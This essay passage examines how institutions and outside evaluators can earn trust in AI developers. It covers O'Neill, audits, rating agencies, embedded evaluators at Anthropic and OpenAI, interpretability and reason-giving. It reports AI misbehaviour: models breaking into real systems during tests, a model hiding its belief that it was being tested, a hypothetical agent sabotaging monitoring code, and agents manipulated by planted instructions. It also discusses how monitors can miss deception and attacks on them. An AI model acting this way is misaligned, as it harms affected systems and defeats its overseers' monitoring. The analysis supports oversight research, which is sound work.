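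This plausibly explains where public trust comes from, but people may feel just as safe with a bad regulator as with a good one, so institutions also have to deserve the trust they create. Laux makes a similar point about human overseers. Studies find that people trust an AI system more when told that a human oversees it, and that trust is misplaced if the overseer is ineffective.

### Why publishing more is not enough

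The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that institutions cannot earn trust just by being open about everything they do. Openness ends secrecy, but she thought deception damages trust more, and people can deceive through what they publish. They can bury an awkward fact in a thousand pages, or word a true statement so that readers draw a false conclusion. People who know that everything they write will become public may also write less candidly.

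O'Neill thought people place trust well when they can question what someone tells them and check at least some of it. A patient may learn more by asking a surgeon what could go wrong, and then asking a follow-up question, than by reading the hospital's published statistics. Since the public can't question every professional, O'Neill proposed "intelligent accountability", in which professionals would account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. Those people would then report their conclusions. She contrasted this with performance targets, which are easy to publish but push professionals to improve the number instead of the work.

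The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem with auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors often could not judge the quality of the medicine or the teaching, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality. The organisation then produced the documents that auditors would want to see. Such an audit can go perfectly without showing whether patients got better.

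On the podcast, Laux gives the example of a company that appoints someone to oversee an AI system and hands her two sheets of paper explaining that errors and bias are bad. If the rule requires overseers to receive instructions, the company has complied. But someone would have to test whether she catches errors after reading the instructions to learn whether they work. Laux would like researchers to test every such policy, but he accepts that testing is slow and expensive compared with using checklists.

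### How the rating agencies failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought huge quantities of mortgage-backed securities, which pay out from the repayments on many home loans. Few investors could examine the loans, so they relied on rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The top rating, triple-A, meant a security was extremely unlikely to default. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave this rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

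Several things went wrong together. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. The agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers would default at once if house prices fell nationwide. This is the same mistake as treating ten studies based on one theory as independent. The agencies' good record with ordinary company bonds also made their ratings of these newer products look more reliable than they were.

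Outsiders had little chance of correcting the agencies. American disclosure rules let companies give them confidential information that investors never saw. Regulations also used ratings to decide what banks and funds could hold, so triple-A ratings were in demand whether or not they were accurate. And the agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's almost $864 million in 2017, long after the losses.

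### Building distrust into the system

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes that institutions plan for such failures by assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that citizens can trust a democracy because the people who design it don't trust politicians. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage a bad ruler can do.

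Laux derives six principles from this, mainly for public bodies that use AI. The last column of the table applies them to the rating agencies, as an illustration:

| Principle | What it requires of oversight | What it could have meant for rating agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that the overseers can do the job | Proof that the models worked for mortgages, including when house prices fell |
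| Periodical mandates | Overseers who rotate | Banks could not have kept hiring the same agency |
| Collective decisions | Several people who decide together | Several agencies, none of them chosen by the bank |
| Limited competence of institutions | No overseer with too much power | Regulations that did not depend so heavily on ratings |
| Justiciability and accountability | Ways to appeal, complain or sue | Investors could have sued over careless ratings |
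| Transparency | Openness about how oversight works and how well | Published assumptions and loan data |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every few years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a complicated system works. Laux also finds that the principles are better at correcting bad incentives than at making overseers competent. A larger panel is harder to bribe, but it won't rate mortgages any better if none of its members understands them.

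### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Institutions sometimes have good reasons to keep a rule secret. If a tax office published its rule for choosing whom to audit, it would help people cheat without being audited. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe how cryptography could let a tax office prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

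Suppose a city uses a secret scoring program to decide who gets public housing, and Ana applies:

1. Before anyone applies, the city publishes a *commitment* to its program. This is a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the program and a secret random key. Nobody can feasibly work out the program from the string, and the city can't feasibly find a second program that fits the same string. The commitment works like a sealed envelope on public display.
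2. The city publishes two more commitments, one to Ana's data and one to her result. It gives her the keys to both, so she can check that the city recorded her income correctly.
3. The city publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that the program in the first envelope, when it runs on the data in the second, produces the result in the third.
4. Ana checks the proof with public software. Every other applicant's proof refers to the same first envelope, so the city must have used the same program for all of them.
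5. If a court later orders the city to hand over the program, the court can check it against the commitment. The city can't substitute a more respectable one.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The colour-blind man's test with the two balls was one, because it convinced him that the balls differed without revealing which was red. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to construct such proofs for a very wide range of claims, including the city's.

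Their method turns the claim into a puzzle about a map. The prover must colour the map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, which is possible only if the claim is true. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and hides every region's colour in its own sealed envelope. The verifier picks one border, and the prover opens the envelopes on either side. The verifier sees two different colours but learns nothing from them, because they were shuffled. If the claim is false, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a false claim therefore has at most a 99% chance of passing one round and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 rounds. Modern methods are much faster and don't need the back-and-forth.

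Kroll and colleagues also deal with decisions that involve chance, such as the American lottery for immigrant visas. In 2011, because of a programming error, more than 90% of the winners were people who had applied in the first two days of a 30-day period, and the government had to cancel the results. Under their scheme, the government would commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with another that it generated in public after applications closed. This would prevent anyone from choosing the winners and let everyone check the draw.

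These proofs show that the city followed its rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair. A program that rejected everyone from one neighbourhood would pass every check. The city could also prove that its program ignores applicants' addresses, but someone would first have to think to ask for that. In the same way, an AI developer could in principle prove that the model answering the public is the one that evaluators tested. This would help with unannounced updates but would not show that the tested model was safe, and such proofs take far more computing than running the model.

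### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have usually set the terms on which outsiders examine their models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Companies can also refuse outside testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

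Also in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they could share. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

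OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports and ask the assessors to delay publication.

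The terms have differed a good deal from one assessment to the next:

| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June 2026) | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's team at Anthropic (from October) | Roughly what an employee can | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must formally confirm what employees tell the team, unless the team can establish it independently |
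| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from December) | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks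 Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them, but the public won't.

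However, Transluce may reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused, and both Transluce and Apollo Research may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Readers who know that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can give it less weight, whereas investors had no such warning about the mortgages behind a triple-A rating.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and its staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

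Comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors overstates the evaluators' power. Supervisors act for a government that can revoke a bank's licence or order it to change its practices. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some powers of this kind over AI developers, but an embedded evaluator can only publish findings.

METR avoids the rating agencies' most obvious conflict of interest. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But METR still depends on the companies because it can't do the work without access, and an evaluator that wants access again has some reason to soften its criticism.

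METR's findings so far don't seem softened to please the companies it reviews. It tests safeguards as well as reading companies' descriptions of them. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results. Power would presumably approve of this kind of audit, because a company can't pass it by having good paperwork.

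Evaluators can also catch the kind of deception that worried O'Neill, intended or not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been true, but only someone who had read both versions could tell that it was misleading.

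### What METR concluded about the risk

METR published two reviews of the same August report. The first, in October, covered the risk that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to give the models good goals.

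This distinction affects how long the verdict lasts, because a judgment that a system is safe only because it is too weak to do serious harm doesn't cover a more capable one. Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

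The reviewers reached these conclusions from Anthropic's internal report alone. For a review the previous year, METR (2025) had also received other internal documents and interviewed key employees. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes at its request. For the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used far more private data. It again found that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

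Someone who read only that METR "agreed the risk was low" would miss most of this. The public can use an institution's approval only if it is short, and the first things lost in shortening it are the reasons that show how far to trust it, as happened with triple-A credit ratings.

### When the failure is in the process around the model

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began with human mistakes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real.

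An ordinary inspector could have prevented the first part of this failure, because checking whether a test machine is connected to the internet requires no knowledge of neural networks. Other industries have long done such checks. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. It adds that testing the finished model could not have caught another incident, in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

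Institutions can vouch for a company's safety procedures much more easily than for a model's goals. They can confirm that the company isolates its test machines, keeps logs that its AI agents can't alter, and reports incidents promptly. This confirmation is valuable because good procedures limit the harm a badly behaved model can do, but it is not enough when the model can get around the procedures.

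### Who checks the checkers

If METR vouches for Anthropic's account of its models, someone has to vouch for METR, which has had security problems of its own. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. Whoever investigated METR would also need checking, and so on without an obvious end. Durán and Formanek encountered the same regress with computer simulations.

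The public can judge an institution's reliability without relying on another expert by waiting for results that anyone can see. Anyone can tell that a plane has crashed, and defaults exposed the rating agencies' mistakes when auditors had not. This method works well where failures are frequent and survivable, but not for a disaster that people must prevent the first time.

The criminologist John Braithwaite suggested arranging the guardians in a circle instead, so that each one watches others. For example, METR can check Anthropic, a rival evaluator can repeat some of METR's work, and journalists and courts can investigate all three. No guardian has to be completely trustworthy, because the others could expose a corrupt one unless they were corrupt too.

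The circle of evaluators deals with dishonesty better than with ignorance. Someone in it still has to have the evidence, as in Hardwig's chain. If the evaluators all believe the same false theory, they will sincerely confirm one another's mistakes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. These scientists would still have to trust METR to report honestly what it saw, but they would not have to trust its interpretation. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The proposal is compatible with O'Neill's doubts about transparency, because the evidence would go to readers with the time and training to assess it. But redaction conflicts with it, as in METR's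 November work on Anthropic, when the company withheld most of the best evidence.

So the regress has to end in people who understand something, but they don't all have to understand the same thing, and none of them has to understand a model's weights. A network engineer can judge whether a test machine was isolated, and a statistician can judge whether a sample was large enough. This becomes difficult when nobody knows what good evidence would look like. Cotra thinks this is currently true of whether AI systems would try to escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring it, and companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" these claims, and that evaluators should do basic research first.

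An institution can still act sensibly when it can't tell whether an AI system is safe. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a new medicine without knowing whether it is dangerous, if the manufacturer hasn't shown it to be safe. The manufacturer then has to produce the evidence or give up. Embedded evaluators can report that the evidence is missing, but they can't make a company wait for it.

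## What does understanding give an overseer that trust cannot?

Embedded evaluators would have fewer gaps in the evidence to report if they could look inside a model and see what it was going to do. People who want overseers to understand AI systems expect four benefits. An overseer who understood a system could foresee how it would behave in untested situations, notice deception that tests miss, and fix the cause when the system went wrong. An organisation could also give the people affected by a decision the reasons they need to contest it.

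Foresight, detection and repair depend largely on understanding a model's inner workings, which interpretability research aims to provide. Giving reasons depends more on understanding the argument for a decision, and an organisation can do much of that without examining the model's weights.

### Foreseeing behaviour in new situations

Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because they know why it stands up. Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers lack this kind of understanding of AI models, so they cannot predict a model's harmful behaviour or rule it out. He bet strongly that an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal most of a model's serious problems, would exist within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

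When a model processes text, each of its artificial neurons (small units of computation) produces a number called an activation. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that stand for a concept, and circuits, which are chains of features that lead to an answer. Amodei gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". If this explanation is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" partway through should change the answer to "Sacramento". A person who had only tested the model on state capitals would know how often it was right, but not what would change its answer.

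In 2025 researchers were far from explaining a whole model like this. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Many neurons also seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that networks mix concepts together to store more of them than they have neurons.

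Some researchers now think the mixing is less of a problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the old image model's design for much of the confusion and argues that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also reports that short descriptions fit neurons well and that neurons' activity is predictable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, helps produce the same word, "John", for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

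These results make the parts of a network easier to read, but predicting what a model will do in a new situation also requires knowing how a vast number of those parts will combine. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks, partly because present-day safety work increasingly needs interpretability. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

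For now, overseers who want to predict a whole model's behaviour have to rely mainly on tests. Behavioural evidence is sometimes enough. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob won't kill him, though he has never examined Bob's brain. But predictions from behaviour are weakest when a system has a reason to behave differently under observation.

### Noticing deception that tests miss

Amodei compares trying to detect a model's deception through conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. Supporters of interpretability argue that a deceptive AI could easily fake its answers, but that faking the computation behind them would be much harder.

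One method for reading that computation translates activations into ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together:

1. The researchers record a list of activations from the model they want to study.
2. The first copy describes the list in words.
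3. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits too much earns a low reward.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Testers who read only the model's output would have missed this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes another technique, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output.

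These translations can be wrong, because training rewards the two copies for recovering the numbers and does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the copies could settle on wording that works as a code between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main findings with other methods. An overseer who cannot check the descriptions with other methods has to trust the translator.

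Nanda once thought that interpretability could offer highly reliable protection against deceptive AI. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who believe this apply a double standard, listing the ways behaviour can mislead but assuming that looking inside a model has no equally serious flaws. Existing tools only approximate what a network does, and researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure.

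To get around this problem, one reader of Nanda's essay proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they try to explain.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three monitors that each miss 10% of deceptive acts would achieve this only if their misses were independent. A monitor that reads activations is valuable mainly because it may miss different acts than a monitor that reads the model's answers.

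In 2025 Nanda thought that monitoring models' written reasoning was probably a better place to start. That approach has become less promising. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes internal monitoring more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The monitors can give an overseer grounds for suspicion that ordinary tests would not, but a clean result is still weak evidence that a model is honest.

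### Correcting a fault at its cause

Suppose an AI agent adds a security hole to the code that monitors other agents. The agent's developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused, but the code would look the same in both cases. Clearer instructions might be enough if the agent was confused, but if it was scheming, the developer has to warn people and re-examine everything else it has done.

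Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a small example of finding the cause of a model's failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the drop to features that detect harm, which interacted with a feature linked to refusing requests and drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

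Goel and colleagues had therefore found a mechanism and predicted, largely correctly, what would happen if they changed it. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns one simple behaviour in an older model. The model's developers also cannot tell from the mechanism alone whether there is a fault to correct or which behaviour to aim for. They might want the model to withhold information from someone planning a poisoning, but prefer it to refuse openly instead of giving a wrong answer.

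Developers can also reduce a fault without finding its cause. Chen and colleagues' AI agents did this for ten known faults, but the benchmark scores could not show whether a method had removed a fault's cause or only the measured symptoms.

After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two problems with the models themselves. The company argued that lasting progress also depends on understanding how such problems arise. This argument is most persuasive for rare and serious faults, which developers can't safely learn about by trial and error.

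### Giving reasons to the people affected

Someone whose mortgage application fails wants to know why, and what would have changed the result. Amodei points out that where the law requires lenders to explain such decisions, they cannot use models they can't explain. Even a model with a track record of 99% accuracy gives one applicant in a hundred the wrong decision, and that applicant needs to know the reason for the decision to show that it is mistaken.

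Lumbroso argues that approving an output is different from grasping the grounds for it, and uses criminal sentencing in Virginia as an example. The state used a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders who might be suitable for alternatives to prison. Judges received the result as a ticked box on a cover sheet. They had to give written reasons for going outside the sentencing guidelines, but the guidelines let them follow or ignore the recommendation. The state counted how often judges complied but did not require them to explain their choice.

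Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied these sentences in 2024. At the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of White defendants. The gap hardly changed when the researchers used an alternative score that included race, so it does not seem to come from differences in actual risk that the official score missed. Among defendants with the same recommended sentence, the official score was also ten percentage points less likely to class Black defendants as low-risk. The study does not establish whether introducing the score widened the sentencing gap.

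Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have made the sentences fairer. A judge who has to justify a decision afterwards can often find a respectable reason for it. Stevenson and Doleac also found the pattern by comparing many cases, without knowing any judge's reasons. But their finding gives a defendant little to use in an appeal, because an average cannot show which sentences were wrong.

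Some courts do require judges to give reasons. In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts and the legal conclusions. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

A reason helps the person affected only if they can do something with it. Lumbroso distinguishes three degrees of openness to checking, which a refused mortgage can illustrate:

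- A **legible** reason is one that another person can read: "We refused the loan because your income is unstable."
- A **contestable** reason also states what would overturn it: "We would have approved the loan if you had shown two years of steady earnings." The applicant can now look for old payslips.
- A **verifiable** reason is one that somebody can check against what the system does, for example by giving it the same application with two years of steady earnings.

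Lumbroso wants every important decision delegated to AI to come with the condition that would have reversed it. He calls an approval a rubber stamp if the approver would have given it whatever the content. An AI can make up a condition, just as it can make up a reason, so he proposes a reconstruction test.

In his example, an agent has to decide how a mobile app will keep its users logged in. It chooses tokens, digital passes stored on the phone, over sessions that the company's server checks at every request. The agent records that tokens suit a phone app better, but that it would choose sessions if the security team needed to be able to cancel a login immediately.

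In the test, someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts what the agent would do if one detail of the task changed. The testers then give the same version of the model the task without the record, once in its original form and once with the change, and compare its choices with the prediction.

| Change to the task | Prediction from the record | A possible explanation if the prediction fails |
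|---|---|---|
| The security team must be able to cancel logins immediately | The agent switches to sessions | The stated condition was only for show |
| The company adds a website | The agent reconsiders its choice | The reader drew too much from the agent's reasoning |
| The app gets a new colour scheme | The agent keeps tokens | The agent had a reason it did not record, or its choices vary at random |

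A failed prediction needs investigation because it may have failed only because the new run lacked information that the agent originally had. A successful prediction shows that the record describes how the model chooses, but not that the model's reasons are good. A lender's model could consistently refuse people for a foolish reason, but applicants would at least know what to challenge.

The test treats understanding as the ability to predict what would change a decision, and running it doesn't require reading the model's weights. It should also be harder to fool than a reader's impression of an explanation, because the testers choose the changes after the agent has written its record. But Lumbroso has not yet run it on any real case or compared it with giving a reviewer only the finished work. Good records may also be hard to get. In ten records from his own projects, the entry that should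 have stated what would reverse the choice described the consequences of being wrong instead.

### Whether asking more of machines is a double standard

Judges and loan officers, like AI systems, cannot fully explain their decisions. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by describing their beliefs and aims, and courts don't require them to describe the state of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues thought that AI decisions should come with the same kind of justification, and that rules requiring an account of a system's internal design could go beyond what is necessary or helpful.

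They are right about what most people need. Someone who was refused a loan couldn't do anything with a list of activations. But their argument doesn't count against Lumbroso's proposal, because Lumbroso asks for reasons that people can use, and asks human judges for them too. The argument also doesn't show that developers can do without interpretability, which they need to find out whether a model's stated aims are its real ones. People have other ways of judging one another's aims.

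In *Accountable partial understanding*, the security researcher Josiah Dykstra (2026) gives a different answer to the charge of a double standard. Dykstra accepts that human minds are opaque, but points out that organisations have spent centuries building ways to hold people to account. An employer can question or dismiss an engineer who approves a bad change, whereas an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned responsibility to someone. Meetings and audits are also designed for work that arrives at human speed. Outsiders can manipulate an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, which is often easier than deceiving an employee. People tend to hesitate or ask for help when a task is beyond them, while AI systems can sound equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

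Someone who agrees with Zerilli could reply that most of these are reasons to build better institutions around AI, and that understanding the AI is a separate matter. Dykstra partly agrees, since he wants to build the kind of accountability for AI agents that people already have. But it also isn't unfair to ask for more evidence about an AI system than about a person, because that evidence is easier to get. Developers can rerun a case through a model thousands of times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier runs. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the case.

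### Accountable partial understanding

No one person fully understands a large software system, even one that people wrote entirely by hand. Dykstra therefore thinks that organisations should aim for what he calls accountable partial understanding, in which people know what they understand, what they are assuming and who is responsible for the rest. He gives six conditions, which can be applied to an engineer who has to approve an AI agent's repair of a login fault:

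| Condition | What it could mean for the repair |
|---|---|
| Clear scope and assumptions | The repair covers password logins, and assumes that the company's clocks agree |
| Evidence that people can inspect | The code passes tests that the agent did not write and could not change |
| Assigned responsibility | A named engineer accepts the repair |
| Visible unknowns | The record states that nobody has tested it on older phones |
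| The ability to act | The engineer has the authority and the tools to undo it |
| Maintenance over time | Someone reviews the approval when the login software changes |

What people need to understand about a system depends on their role. The engineer needs to know what changed and why, while the person running the system needs to know what it is doing now and how to stop it. A customer who cannot log in needs to know how to complain. Dykstra would also give an agent less authority when the evidence is weaker. For example, an agent defending a network might block suspicious traffic for an hour on its own but need a person's approval to change the rules permanently.

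He proposes two ways to test whether such a scheme works. Auditors can pick an action and see whether each claim behind it leads to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. They can also deliberately change something, such as software the repair depends on, and time how long the organisation takes to notice that its approval may no longer be valid. These checks would help against the problem Michael Power found with audits, where organisations produced documents to satisfy the auditor, since an organisation could fill in all six rows of the table and still take a month to notice the change.

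Dykstra proposes a framework but reports no trial of it. He acknowledges that it cannot remove unknowns that nobody has thought of. For example, a list of untested phones would not reveal a fault that a scheming agent had hidden somewhere else. The framework does help people decide where human understanding is worth the effort. The engineer might study the password-checking code line by line and rely on tests for the colour of the login button.

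### A conference that requires authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting that require authors to understand what they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee explains that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every paper needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Submissions are public, under the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

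The committee could use a proof checker to find out whether a theorem is true, so the video must serve another purpose. It gives other researchers someone who can explain the ideas. When Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could explain all of it. The video also puts an author's reputation behind the claim to understand the proof, which matters more when reviewers are short of time. The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

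A video is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), some theoretical computer scientists have proposed a more demanding check for hiring. Committees would consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them. In an interview, the committee can change an assumption in a theorem from one of those works and ask the candidate what happens to the proof.
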